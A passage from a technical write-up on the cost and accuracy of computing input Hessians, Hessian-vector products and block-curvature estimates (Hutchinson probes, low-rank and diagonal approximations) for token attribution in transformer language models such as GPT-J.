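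Another reply is to smooth the function by averaging it, or its derivatives, over random perturbations of the input. Averaging the derivatives does not help with a ReLU kink, because the Hessian is zero at almost every sampled point. Averaging the function before differentiating turns the kink into a gradual bend, with curvature that extends to either side. The noise must be large enough for that curvature to reach the input. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the origin, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate gives the smoothed function a second derivative of about 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for a standard deviation of 0.5.

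One can also keep the second-order estimate but divide the change into several steps and recompute the derivatives after each. This also guards against overshooting. At z = 0, softplus has a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 0.25. For a step of 6, the first-order estimate is 3.0 and the second-order estimate is 7.5, while the true change is 5.3. *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes such overshoot in language models and bounds the error that remains after a second-order correction by L‖δ‖³/6, where δ is the step and L limits how fast the Hessian changes. Halving the step divides that bound by eight, so taking two steps can reduce the total error bound to a quarter, provided there is enough compute to repeat the correction at each step.

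## What Hessian-vector products and full blocks cost in a transformer

The second-order term for one chosen edit needs only one Hessian-vector product, which takes about as much compute as one more gradient. Computing the exact blocks takes about two million such products in a 6-billion-parameter model with a 512-token prompt.

### The product without the matrix

As noted earlier, a small step δ changes the gradient by about Hδ. Setting δ = rv for a vector v, dividing by the number r and letting r shrink to zero gives

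Hv = d/dr ∇f(X + rv), at r = 0

so a Hessian-vector product is the derivative of the gradient along v. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, turned this identity into an algorithm. One takes every line of the program that computes the gradient and differentiates it with respect to r, using the ordinary sum, product and chain rules. The result is exact apart from rounding, and takes about as much computation as the gradient.

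A network with one hidden layer shows how this works. Let h = Wx and f = uᵀφ(h), where the activation function φ acts on each hidden unit separately. The gradient is Wᵀ(φ′(h) ⊙ u), where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Differentiating both steps along v gives

ḣ = Wv

Hv = Wᵀ(φ″(h) ⊙ ḣ ⊙ u)

Computing this Hessian-vector product takes two multiplications by W, as many as computing f and its gradient, without forming a matrix of second derivatives. Pearlmutter's equations are for the parameter Hessian, so they include extra terms because the weights vary too. Those terms disappear for the input Hessian, where the weights are constant.

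The information in a Hessian-vector product Hv depends on v. If v is a complete edit δ, the dot product of δ with Hδ gives the second-order term for that edit. If v keeps only token i's part of the edit, with zeros elsewhere, the result contains Hⱼᵢδᵢ for every token j. The dot product of each piece with δⱼ estimates the interaction between tokens i and j. One product therefore covers token i's interactions with all the other tokens, and T products, one per token, fill a complete table of pairwise interactions for one set of edits. If v is 1 in a single coordinate and 0 elsewhere, the product is one column of H.

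### Three ways to differentiate a gradient

Automatic differentiation, which software frameworks use to compute derivatives, has two modes. Forward mode computes a directional derivative, called a tangent, alongside every value as the network runs. Reverse mode, or backpropagation, stores the values from the forward pass and then works backward from the output. A Hessian-vector product needs two rounds of differentiation, at least one of them normally in reverse mode.

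Reverse-over-reverse differentiation, or double backward, computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and backpropagates through that calculation. It is easy to implement, but the second backward pass needs stored values from both the forward pass and the first backward pass. Forward-over-reverse differentiation, Pearlmutter's method, sends tangents through the forward pass and then the backward pass, and needs only the values that an ordinary gradient would store. Reverse-over-forward differentiation computes the directional derivative ∇fᵀv in forward mode and backpropagates through it.

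All three methods give the same answer, but their speed depends on the software. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts timed them on an A100 GPU for two image networks and the language model BERT. In JAX, a compiled Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for BERT and the image transformer, and forward-over-reverse was slower than double backward, contrary to theory. Products needed two to three times the memory of a gradient. The benchmark used parameter Hessians, 32-token sequences for BERT and PyTorch 2.1, so it is weak evidence about long prompts or current versions.

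### Finite differences and 16-bit rounding

One can also skip the second differentiation and compare two gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇f(X + εv) − ∇f(X − εv)] / 2ε

This requires no support for second derivatives, which is a large advantage in practice. Granziol and Juarev (2026) used it in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* to study the parameter Hessian of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model.

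The step size ε is hard to choose. The error from ignoring higher derivatives grows as ε², while the rounding error grows as machine epsilon divided by ε. Machine epsilon is the gap between 1 and the next number the format can represent. The best step is therefore proportional to the cube root of machine epsilon, and the smallest error to its two-thirds power. For 32-bit numbers, Granziol and Juarev put the best step at 0.001 to 0.01 and the error at about 0.00001. For bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which many language models run, the best step is about 0.1 and the error is about 0.01, a thousand times larger than for 32-bit numbers.

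Pearlmutter identified two places where a finite-difference Hessian-vector product loses precision: the subtraction of two nearly equal gradients, and the sum X + εv, where a small number can vanish when added to a large one. Suppose a prompt has two million embedding coordinates and v is a vector of length 1 spread evenly over them. Each coordinate of v is then about 0.0007, so ε = 0.1 changes each embedding coordinate by about 0.00007. In bfloat16, any coordinate larger than about 0.03 rounds back to its old value, so most of the perturbation may never reach the network. Storing the embeddings in 32 bits solves this only at the input, because every later layer that computes in bfloat16 rounds again.

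The range of usable steps can be narrow. Granziol and Juarev found clear structure in the Hessian eigenvalues of Pythia-160M, a small language model, for steps between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the eigenvalues looked like those of a random matrix. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) found a similar window for first derivatives of GPT2-Large in bfloat16, and recommends choosing the step on the exact model being used.

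Exact differentiation has no step size to choose, but it is still subject to rounding error. *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) compared bfloat16 with 32-bit arithmetic in image generators of 0.6 and 2 billion parameters. The tangents lost considerably more accuracy in bfloat16 than the outputs did. Calculating second derivatives accurately may therefore require 32-bit arithmetic, which is much slower.

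A large step can also be useful. Granziol and Juarev prove that the second difference of the function itself,

[f(x + εv) − 2f(x) + f(x − εv)] / ε²

equals a weighted average of the curvature along the line from x − εv to x + εv. The weight is greatest at x and falls linearly to zero at both ends. For ReLU(z) at z = −0.5, the second derivative is zero, but the second difference with ε = 1 is 0.5, because the interval includes the kink at zero. So if ε is as large as the edit of interest, three forward passes can detect a bend that the Hessian at the original prompt misses.

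### Counting operations

Let N now stand for the number of parameters. Multiplying by a weight matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token. A backward pass to the inputs multiplies by the transposes of the same matrices, which takes another 2N. Computing a gradient with respect to the embeddings therefore takes about 4N operations per token. Training takes 2N more to compute the gradients with respect to the weights, which an attribution does not use.

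Computing a Hessian-vector product requires propagating a tangent through both the forward and backward passes, which adds 4N to the 4N for the gradient. A single product therefore takes 8N from scratch. Further products at the same prompt can reuse the stored values, so each takes only 4N.

These counts leave out the part of attention that grows with the square of the prompt length. In every layer, attention compares each of the T tokens' queries with up to T keys and averages up to T values, which takes about 4T²d operations in the forward pass. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers and d = 4,096. At T = 512, this part adds about 2% to its forward pass, and it would equal the rest at around 26,000 tokens. It adds more to a Hessian-vector product, about 6%, because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and the product rule turns each such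 multiplication into two.

For GPT-J with 512 tokens, the input has T × d = 2,097,152 coordinates, and the full Hessian has 4.4 trillion entries. One gradient takes about 12 trillion operations. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives the following times, without the attention term:

| | Gradients or products | Time at peak speed | Size of result in 32-bit |
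|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 1 | 0.04 seconds | 8.4 MB |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 2 seconds | 8.4 MB |
| One further Hessian-vector product | 1 | 0.04 seconds | 8.4 MB |
| All pairwise interactions for one set of edits | 512 | 20 seconds | 1 MB |
| One diagonal block | 4,096 | 2.7 minutes | 67 MB |
| All 512 diagonal blocks | 2,097,152 | 23 hours | 34 GB |
| Full Hessian | 2,097,152 | 23 hours | 17.6 TB |

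All these times are lower limits because real programs run well below peak speed. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the A100's peak is 16 times lower, so 23 hours become about 15 days. For a single prompt and target token, exact blocks take about 42,000 times as much compute as a 50-step run of Integrated Gradients.

### Why diagonal blocks cost as much as the whole matrix

Keeping only the diagonal blocks reduces storage by a factor of 512, but does not reduce the number of products. The standard way to build a Hessian is to compute one product for each coordinate, as *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues, 2019) does for small networks. A product for one coordinate of token i returns a column through all 512 blocks that involve token i, even when only the piece in the diagonal block is needed.

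If one vector covers several tokens, the result at token i is Hᵢᵢvᵢ plus the sum of Hᵢⱼvⱼ over the other tokens, and the unwanted terms cannot be separated out. No other choice of vectors avoids this problem. With fewer than T × d products, some nonzero vector u is perpendicular to every vector used, so H and H + uuᵀ give identical products. Their diagonals differ, however, because uuᵀ has a positive diagonal entry wherever u is nonzero. Even the sum of the diagonal entries therefore cannot be determined exactly from fewer products, unless more is known about H. Practical methods such as HETA use an estimate from a few random probes instead.

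In a decoder-only model, changing token i has no effect on earlier positions, so the tangents there are zero. Pearlmutter points out that a program can skip such zeros when v has few nonzero entries. The diagonal block for token i also needs no backward tangents from before position i, which saves about half the work on average. The full matrix gets the same saving, because its remaining entries follow from symmetry.

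The Gauss-Newton term depends on the embeddings only through first derivatives of the final hidden state. That state has 4,096 coordinates in GPT-J, so 4,096 ordinary backward passes give the exact Gauss-Newton term for every pair of tokens. These passes take about 81 seconds at peak speed, roughly a thousandth of the 23 hours needed for the full Hessian. Nearly all of that time therefore goes to the network curvature term.

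Discarding the off-diagonal blocks also loses information, and it is hard to judge how much from a small part of the matrix. In *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)*, Ilin (2025) computed exact parameter Hessians for up to 1,800 weights at a time in OPT-125M, a small language model, and described them as approximately diagonal. On Qwen-0.6B, Granziol and Juarev kept only each layer's block of the parameter Hessian and multiplied it by a random vector. Compared with the full Hessian's product, the relative error averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity was only 0.31.

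The two findings are compatible, because many small entries can outweigh one large one. If a row has a diagonal entry of 1 and two million off-diagonal entries of size 0.01 and random sign, the off-diagonal entries together have a norm of about 14. A matrix that looks diagonal in a plot can therefore act quite differently from a diagonal matrix when multiplied by a vector. Both studies concern weights, so they don't show how large the blocks between different tokens are.

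### Passing exact blocks backward through the layers

*Exact Calculation of the Hessian Matrix for the Multilayer Perceptron* (1992) gives another exact method for small feedforward networks, extending backpropagation to compute all the second derivatives. The recursion of Botev and colleagues, described earlier, has a similar purpose. With 1,000 units per layer, its matrix for each layer has a million entries and takes up about 4 MB, and a single backward pass computes the matrices for all layers.

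Applying the recursion to a transformer requires a matrix that covers the activations of all the tokens together. The feedforward layers are not the obstacle, since they process each token separately and each block of the matrix can pass through them on its own. Attention mixes the blocks. Let Kⱼₖ be the block for tokens j and k at the output of an attention layer, and let Aⱼᵢ be the Jacobian of output j with respect to input i. The diagonal block for token i at the layer's input is

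Σⱼ Σₖ AⱼᵢᵀKⱼₖAₖᵢ + the attention layer's own curvature

The sum includes blocks for every pair of tokens that attend to token i, so computing exact diagonal blocks at the embeddings requires carrying the off-diagonal blocks through all the layers above. For GPT-J, the resulting matrix takes up 17.6 TB at each layer. Inside the feedforward layers, which have four times as many units, the corresponding matrix would have 16 times as many entries and take up 281 TB.

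The layer's own curvature is also more complicated than the diagonal matrix in the feedforward recursion, because attention connects different positions. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) works out the corresponding terms for the weights of a complete transformer block, and they involve a tensor of second derivatives of the softmax. The formulas are exact, but evaluating them for all pairs of tokens takes a lot of computation.

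The recursion would not save any arithmetic either. Multiplying a matrix with T × d rows by a layer's Jacobian on both sides takes about as many operations as sending T × d tangents forward and backward through that layer. Hessian-vector products take about as many operations with one column in memory at a time.

### Memory and attention kernels

Differentiating a gradient requires a record of how the program computed it, which for double backward includes the intermediate values of the backward pass. If this record stays in memory, each further product takes 4N operations per token. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only some activations and recomputing the others during the backward pass, but each product then takes 12N operations per token if the program computes products one at a time. It runs the values and tangents forward, runs both forward again to recover what it did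 not store, and then runs both backward. Processing many vectors together reduces the extra computation because they share the recomputed values, but each vector needs memory for its own tangents.

Attention causes the most serious memory problem. A direct implementation stores a T × T matrix of attention weights for every head. In GPT-J, these matrices total 235 MB in 16-bit numbers at 512 tokens and 60 GB at 8,192 tokens, and a second derivative requires several matrices of that size. FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation, avoids storing them. It processes attention in small tiles within the GPU's fast memory, keeps one normalizing number per query, and recomputes the attention weights during the backward pass. Fused kernels like this one (GPU programs that combine several operations) have hand-written backward passes, which the framework can't differentiate again unless someone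 supplies a rule for doing so.

In the PyTorch forum thread *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, one user reported that a transformer that had worked in version 1.13 raised an error in version 2.1, because the fused kernel's backward pass had no derivative. The suggested workaround was to write attention in plain matrix operations. In September 2026, *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reported that PyTorch still had no accelerated attention backend that supported double backward. A program that needs exact second derivatives therefore has to use the slower "math" backend, which stores the full matrices, and it loses the fast kernel for ordinary gradients as well.

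FlashBoB is a kernel that fills this gap. It computes the second derivative of attention in two sweeps over the tiles, storing two extra numbers per query. Four sweeps would seem necessary, because some sums over a whole row must be complete before others can start. But Givans and colleagues show that these sums enter the later formulas only as simple corrections, which the kernel can apply at the end. In a test of one attention layer on an 80 GB A100, the math backend ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens, while FlashBoB reached 262,144.

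Complete models gain less, because attention is only part of the work. For Llama 3.2 1B at 4,096 tokens, on a newer B300 GPU, FlashBoB reduced the time for a second-order step from 653 to 247 milliseconds and the peak memory from 152.5 to 39.8 GiB. These steps differentiated the loss with respect to the weights, but the same attention kernel would also work for the input Hessian. The tests covered heads with up to 128 coordinates, so FlashBoB is untested for the GPT-J example, where heads have 256. At 512 tokens, the math backend is practical anyway.

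### Forward-mode kernels

Developers of image and video generators have written FlashAttention kernels for forward mode, because some of their training methods need the derivative of a network's output along a given direction. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) gives the formula. Let S be the scaled scores between queries and keys, P the attention weights, V the values and O = PV the output, with dots for tangents. Then

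Ȯ = PV̇ + (P ⊙ Ṡ)V − a ⊙ O

where aᵢ is the average of Ṡ over row i, weighted by P, and multiplies the whole of output row i. Every term is a sum over keys, so a kernel can accumulate it tile by tile without storing P. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) puts the cost at about three times that of ordinary attention. *Causal-rCM* (2026) extends the approach to custom attention masks, and *Channel Match* (2026) uses a kernel of this kind at 30,000 tokens, where PyTorch's standard forward mode runs out of memory.

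A Hessian-vector product requires more than a tangent of the attention output. Forward-over-reverse differentiation also needs tangents of attention's backward pass, and reverse-over-forward needs a backward pass through the tangent calculation. The *Channel Match* kernel supports forward and reverse mode separately but has no rule for combining them. *Terminal Velocity Matching* includes a backward pass through the tangents, so its kernels could be used for reverse-over-forward products.

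With plain attention, the frameworks already provide everything else. JAX's *The Autodiff Cookbook* shows how to compute Hessian-vector products by nesting two gradients, then gives a more efficient version that combines forward and reverse mode. In PyTorch, jacfwd combines forward mode with batching over vectors, so applying it to a gradient produces many Hessian columns at a time. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) reports that the math backend supports both operations, and that forward mode also works with checkpointing and with models split across several GPUs, provided it is applied inside the wrapper that handles the splitting.

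If the kernels lack a differentiation rule for Hessian-vector products, finite differences can be used instead. They need only two ordinary gradients, so they work with any version of FlashAttention, but they take 8N operations per token for each vector instead of 4N and introduce rounding error.

### Taylor mode

Taylor-mode differentiation gets second derivatives from a forward pass alone. It follows the path x + tv through the network and carries three quantities for every intermediate value: the value itself and its first and second derivatives in t. If one step of the network applies a function φ to a value h with derivatives h₁ and h₂, the new second derivative is

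φ″(h)h₁² + φ′(h)h₂

This gives vᵀHv at the output without a backward pass or stored activations. For R directions, the program carries 1 + 2R vectors, because all directions share the value and each adds two vectors.

*Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (Dangel, Zeinhofer and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 1 + R + 1 when only the sum over directions is needed. The rule above is linear in h₂, so the program can add up the second derivatives at the start and carry only their sum. With one direction per coordinate, the sum is the trace of the Hessian. In the paper's test on a five-layer network with 50 inputs, the collapsed method computed an exact trace in 0.33 milliseconds per example, compared with 0.61 for nested differentiation and 0.60 for ordinary Taylor mode. It also used 70 to 80% as much memory as nested differentiation.

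By the same count, collapsing would roughly halve the arithmetic for the exact traces of all of GPT-J's diagonal blocks, reducing the time to about 11 hours. It would not help compute the full blocks, because each Taylor pass returns only one number per direction, while a Hessian-vector product returns a whole column. Reconstructing a symmetric 4,096 by 4,096 block would take about 8.4 million directions with Taylor passes, compared with 4,096 Hessian-vector products.

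Taylor-mode software is also less mature. Every operation needs its own Taylor rule, and the PyTorch implementation by Dangel and colleagues covers only a few operations. JAX's version covers more but is still experimental, and in Dangel and colleagues' tests it was 50% slower than nested differentiation at computing a trace. Their timings are for plain feedforward networks. In a transformer, the second derivative of the attention scores also contains a product of query and key tangents for every direction. This product is a T × T calculation that collapsing does not remove.

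## Estimating block curvature from a few products

The number of Hessian-vector products an explanation requires depends on how it summarizes the input Hessian. For a 512-token prompt in GPT-J, computing the exact blocks takes about two million products, but about a dozen can be enough to roughly estimate the total curvature in each token's own block. Other summaries take at least one product per token.

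### One random vector for all tokens

Let u be a vector with one entry for every embedding coordinate, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. A random vector that multiplies the Hessian in this way is a probe. Let uᵢ and (Hu)ᵢ denote the parts of u and Hu that belong to token i. Then

uᵢ · (Hu)ᵢ = uᵢᵀHᵢᵢuᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ uᵢᵀHᵢⱼuⱼ

The product of two different entries of u averages to zero, while the square of any entry is 1. The sum over other tokens therefore averages to zero, and the first term averages to the sum of the diagonal entries of Hᵢᵢ, so the expected value is the trace of Hᵢᵢ. One Hessian-vector product gives such an estimate for every token, and averaging over m independent probes reduces the noise.

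This is a blockwise form of Hutchinson's estimator, which uses uᵀHu to estimate the trace of a whole matrix. Baston and Nakatsukasa (2022) explain in *Stochastic diagonal estimation* that multiplying u and Hu entry by entry estimates each diagonal entry of H, and that adding up all the entries gives Hutchinson's estimate. Adding up only the d entries for one token estimates the trace of that token's block.

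If every coordinate of token i's embedding moves up or down at random by ε, the second-order change in f averages ½ε² times the trace of Hᵢᵢ. Positive and negative curvature cancel in this average, so a block can have strong curvature but a trace of zero.

The squared norm of (Hu)ᵢ avoids the cancellation. It expands to a sum of terms uⱼᵀHᵢⱼᵀHᵢₖuₖ over all pairs of tokens j and k. Terms with j ≠ k average to zero, and each term with j = k averages to the trace of HᵢⱼᵀHᵢⱼ, which is the sum of the squared entries of Hᵢⱼ. So

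E‖(Hu)ᵢ‖² = Σⱼ ‖Hᵢⱼ‖²

where ‖Hᵢⱼ‖ is the Frobenius norm, or size, of the block. *Norm and trace estimation with random rank-one vectors* (2020) uses the same identity to estimate the norm of a general matrix. The sum is the squared size of token i's whole row of blocks. Multiplied by ε², it approximates the average squared change in token i's gradient when every embedding in the prompt moves at random by ε. A large value therefore suggests that a gradient score for that token is unstable.

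The row's size does not show how much of the curvature lies in the token's own block. A separate probe v for each token, with random signs uᵢ at token i and zeros elsewhere, isolates that block. For this probe, (Hv)ᵢ = Hᵢᵢuᵢ, and its squared norm averages to ‖Hᵢᵢ‖². With m probes per token, this takes T × m products. The same products contain Hⱼᵢuᵢ for every other token j, so they also estimate the sizes of all the off-diagonal blocks.

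Two products can, in principle, replace the separate probes. They use two copies of one sign vector u, called v and v′. Each token's part is multiplied by an independent random sign, sᵢ in v and s′ᵢ in v′. Then sᵢs′ᵢ(Hv)ᵢ·(Hv′)ᵢ also averages to ‖Hᵢᵢ‖², because every term involving another token averages to zero. But with 512 tokens and blocks of equal size, the standard deviation of this estimate is more than 22 times the true value, and averaging it down to 10% of the true value would take about 100,000 products. One round of separate probes takes 512 products and already reaches 10% if each block's curvature is spread evenly over 200 directions.

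Computing interactions along chosen edits requires only the T products described earlier, without random vectors. If it is enough to know the sum of each token's own curvature term and all its interactions, a single product with the full edit δ gives that sum for every token.

### Noise from other tokens

The two parts of uᵢ · (Hu)ᵢ are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Inside the block, each pair of different coordinates a and b contributes 2hₐᵦuₐuᵦ, which has variance 4hₐᵦ². Each entry of a cross-token block appears once with its own random sign, so it contributes its square. For one probe, this gives

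Var = 2 × (sum of squared off-diagonal entries of Hᵢᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖Hᵢⱼ‖²

The same result follows from summing the variances and covariances that Baston and Nakatsukasa derive for individual diagonal entries. Those diagonal entries add no noise. *Monte Carlo Methods for Estimating the Diagonal of a Real Symmetric Matrix* (2022) points out that one sign vector recovers a diagonal matrix exactly, and shows that the error bound shrinks as the diagonal becomes more dominant.

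In a long prompt, the second part of the variance can be much larger than the first. Suppose all the blocks for a 512-token GPT-J prompt have the same Frobenius norm, and Hᵢᵢ is diagonal with all 4,096 diagonal entries equal to λ. The trace is 4,096λ, and the other 511 blocks in the row add noise with a standard deviation of about 1,447λ, or 35% of the trace. Thirteen probes reduce this to 10%. If half of the diagonal entries are instead −λ, the noise stays the same but the true trace is zero, so no number of probes can give a small relative error.

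Cortinovis and Kressner (2020), in *On randomized trace estimates for indefinite matrices with an application to determinants*, bound the absolute rather than the relative error of trace estimates for matrices with both positive and negative eigenvalues. Their bound depends on the Frobenius norm and the largest eigenvalue magnitude. In one of their examples, half the eigenvalues are 1 and half are −1, and the number of Gaussian probes needed for a fixed absolute error grows in proportion to the matrix size. The input Hessian can also have eigenvalues of both signs, because of the network curvature term.

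Separate probes remove the cross-token noise, but each round takes T products. For the same accuracy, they need fewer products than shared probes only if the cross-token part of the variance is more than T − 1 times the within-block part. If all blocks have the same size and mostly off-diagonal entries, shared probes need about half as many products as separate probes.

The row-size estimate is more reliable. Its variance per probe is at most twice the square of the true value, so with m probes the relative standard deviation is at most √(2/m), whatever the signs of the eigenvalues. The row-size estimate also helps in judging the trace estimate, whose variance with m probes is at most 2/m times the squared row size. A trace estimate well below the square root of that bound in magnitude may be mostly noise.

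### A two-token example

Take two tokens with two coordinates each. With semicolons separating the rows of each block, let

H₁₁ = [3, 1; 1, −1]

H₁₂ = [2, 0; 0, 1]

H₂₂ = [1, 0; 0, −1]

and let H₂₁ be the transpose of H₁₂. The probe u = (1, 1, 1, 1) gives Hu = (6, 1, 3, 0). Token 1's trace estimate is 6 + 1 = 7, and its squared row size is 36 + 1 = 37.

| | True value | Estimate from this probe | Standard deviation for one probe |
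|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of H₁₁ | 2 | 7 | 3.0 |
| Trace of H₂₂ | 0 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Squared size of row 1 | 17 | 37 | 13.6 |
| Squared size of row 2 | 7 | 9 | 4.5 |

Averaging the estimates over all 16 possible sign vectors gives the true values. The variance of the first trace estimate is 9, of which 4 comes from the off-diagonal entries of H₁₁ and 5 from the cross-token block H₁₂. The variance of the second is 5, all from H₁₂.

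The separate probe (0, 0, 1, 1) gives the product (2, 1, 1, −1). Token 2's part gives a trace of 0 and a squared size of 2, both exact because H₂₂ is diagonal. Token 1 needs an average over the probes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0), which give 4 and 0 for the trace and 16 and 8 for the squared size. Their means, 2 and 12, are the true values. A score based on the trace would miss token 2's own curvature, because H₂₂ has zero trace even though it is not zero.

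For the edits δ₁ = (1, 1) and δ₂ = (1, −1), two Hessian-vector products give own-curvature terms of 4 and 0 and an interaction of 1, without sampling error. Four products would give the whole Hessian, whereas reducing the standard deviation of the trace estimate for token 1 from 3.0 to 0.3 would take 100 shared random probes. Random probes save work only when there are far more coordinates than probes.

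### How many products each summary takes

The last column gives the count for GPT-J with 512 tokens, using 10 probes for the sampled quantities and rank 64 for the low-rank approximation.

| Quantity | Products | Error, apart from rounding | GPT-J example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order term for one complete edit | 1 | None | 1 |
| Trace of every diagonal block | m | Noise from off-diagonal entries and other tokens; falls as 1/√m | 10 |
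| Squared size of every row of blocks | m | Relative standard deviation at most √(2/m) | 10 |
| All interactions for one set of edits | T | None | 512 |
| Squared size of every diagonal block | T × m | Relative standard deviation at most √(2/m) | 5,120 |
| Squared size of every block | T × m | The same, for each block | 5,120 |
| Rank-k approximation of H | 2k | At least the discarded part of the spectrum | 128 |
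| All entries of H | T × d | None | 2,097,152 |

With 10 probes, the bound √(2/m) is 45%. The actual error is smaller if the curvature is spread over many directions.

### Refinements of Hutchinson's estimator

Because the noise falls only as 1/√m, ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many probes. *Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2020) reduces the noise by treating the largest eigenvalues separately. It uses a third of the products to multiply the matrix by random vectors, and finds an orthonormal basis Q for the results. It uses another third to compute the exact trace of the part of the matrix within Q, and the last third to apply Hutchinson's estimator to what remains.

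For positive semidefinite matrices, whose eigenvalues are never negative, Hutch++ achieves a relative error ε with a number of products proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². It needs fewer products because removing the k largest eigenvalues leaves a matrix with a Frobenius norm of at most the original trace divided by √k, which leaves Hutchinson's estimator much less noise to average out.

*XTrace* (Epperly, Tropp and Webber, 2023) makes better use of the same products. For each random vector, the method builds the basis Q from all the others, uses that one vector to estimate the remainder, and averages the results. It needs only m products for m/2 random vectors because it shares calculations between them. On a test matrix with rapidly decaying eigenvalues, its error fell exponentially as m increased. A related method, XDiag, estimates all the diagonal entries. Summing these estimates within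 each token would give every block trace from one set of products.

These gains depend on the spectrum. *Dynamic Trace Estimation* (2021) notes that, for general matrices, all known methods needed at least on the order of 1/ε² products to achieve an error of ε times the Frobenius norm. Meyer and colleagues found that Hutch++ outperformed Hutchinson's estimator in experiments on matrices with both positive and negative eigenvalues, although their relative-error guarantee does not cover such matrices. Replacing H with the Fisher information, which omits the network curvature term, would give a positive semidefinite matrix, and the guarantee would then apply to that matrix's total trace. The experiments in these papers involve problems such as counting triangles in graphs and computing quantum partition functions, so they provide little evidence of how large the gain would be on the input Hessian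 of a language model.

### Low-rank approximation

A low-rank approximation keeps the directions in which H is largest and discards the rest. The randomized method multiplies H by k random vectors, finds an orthonormal basis Q for the results, and computes HQ. The approximation, QQᵀH, takes 2k products. The Nyström method needs only k products but requires a positive semidefinite matrix, as Epperly and colleagues note. For GPT-J, rank 64 takes 128 products, or about five seconds at peak speed, and each set of 64 vectors occupies 0.5 GB, compared with 17.6 TB for the full Hessian. Approximating every diagonal block separately at the same rank would take 65,536 products and about 43 minutes.

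Nilsen and colleagues use Lanczos iteration, another standard method, which finds selected eigenvalues and eigenvectors through repeated Hessian-vector products. Their code keeps the algebraically largest eigenvalues, which suits a loss that curves mostly upward. The Gauss-Newton term of a log-probability curves downward, so an input Hessian requires selecting eigenvalues by magnitude instead.

The best rank-k approximation of H has a squared Frobenius error equal to the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. If all 2,097,152 singular values were equal, rank 64 would capture 0.003% of the squared norm. If the jth were proportional to 1/j, rank 64 would leave a Frobenius error of about 10%, but the many discarded values would still make up 69% of the sum of all the singular values. A low-rank approximation can therefore have a small Frobenius error and still give a poor estimate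 of a trace.

It can also distort scores that add up absolute values. Pramanik and colleagues bound the error for a token by the Frobenius error times √d. But a row of blocks has d rows and T × d columns, so the correct factor for a sum of absolute entries is d√T. For the GPT-J prompt, this is about 93,000 instead of 64, which makes the guarantee far weaker. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation assumes a decaying spectrum and that a flat one would require a higher rank.

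Direct evidence of decay in language models comes mostly from parameter Hessians. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) took second derivatives with respect to the singular values of the weight matrices in a Llama 2-7B model fine-tuned for mathematics. Most of the eigenvalues lay below a power-law curve, but the calculation set all entries between different layers to zero. Granziol and Juarev estimated the spectrum of the 120-billion-parameter model from 10 Lanczos iterations on 64-token sequences. They found very large negative eigenvalues, but 10 iterations are too few to show in detail how the rest decay. The softmax curvature that Liu and colleagues measured has a few dominant directions and a long tail. It is closer to the input Hessian than the parameter Hessians are, but it omits the network curvature term, which could decay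 faster or more slowly.

### Propagating only the diagonal

Elsayed and Mahmood (2022), in *HesScale*, avoid random probes altogether. They simplify the backward recursion for exact curvature by discarding all off-diagonal entries at every layer, following an approach that Becker and LeCun introduced in 1989. Let cᵢ be the estimated second derivative of the loss at unit i, and let g and c′ be the first and second derivatives at the next layer. The rule is

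cᵢ = a′ᵢ² Σₖ Wₖᵢ² c′ₖ + a″ᵢ Σₖ Wₖᵢ gₖ

with W and a as before. The recursion starts from the exact diagonal of the softmax curvature, p(1 − p) for each class, which Elsayed and Mahmood found made the approximation much more accurate. One backward pass then produces an estimate for every coordinate, at about the cost of ordinary backpropagation.

More computation does not reduce the error, because the rule always omits the same entries. For example, if two classes are equally likely and an input raises both logits at rate 1, the probabilities do not change. The true curvature of the loss is therefore zero, but the rule gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the input instead raises one logit and lowers the other at the same rate, the true curvature is 1 and the rule still gives 0.5.

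Elsayed and Mahmood compared the method with exact parameter Hessians in a network with three hidden layers of 16 tanh units, using randomly generated data and 40 random initializations. They report high accuracy, but the derivation assumes that each activation function acts on one unit at a time. In a transformer, attention and normalization violate this assumption. One could extend the rule by dropping off-diagonal terms there too, but this would remove the cross-token terms in attention that are needed to propagate an exact diagonal block back to the embeddings. The size of the resulting error can't be estimated from tests on a small tanh network.

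### Using only the last layers

Pramanik and colleagues estimate the input Hessians of language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters using random probes, rank-64 approximations, second derivatives from only some layers, and windows over the prompt. They evaluate the resulting token scores but don't compare the approximate blocks with exact ones. A score can be useful even if its estimate of H is poor, particularly when the score also contains other terms.

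For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, second-order terms are computed only in the last six of the model's 80 layers. One of two ways to do this is to differentiate with respect to the hidden states entering the sixth-last layer. This skips the tangents through the lower 74 layers, so each product takes less than a tenth of the usual computation. But each hidden state already contains information from earlier tokens, so a block describes a position in the network rather than the token originally at that position.

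The other way keeps the embeddings as inputs but treats the lower layers as linear. If J is the Jacobian of the hidden states with respect to the embeddings and H_top is the Hessian of the upper layers, the approximation is

H ≈ JᵀH_top J

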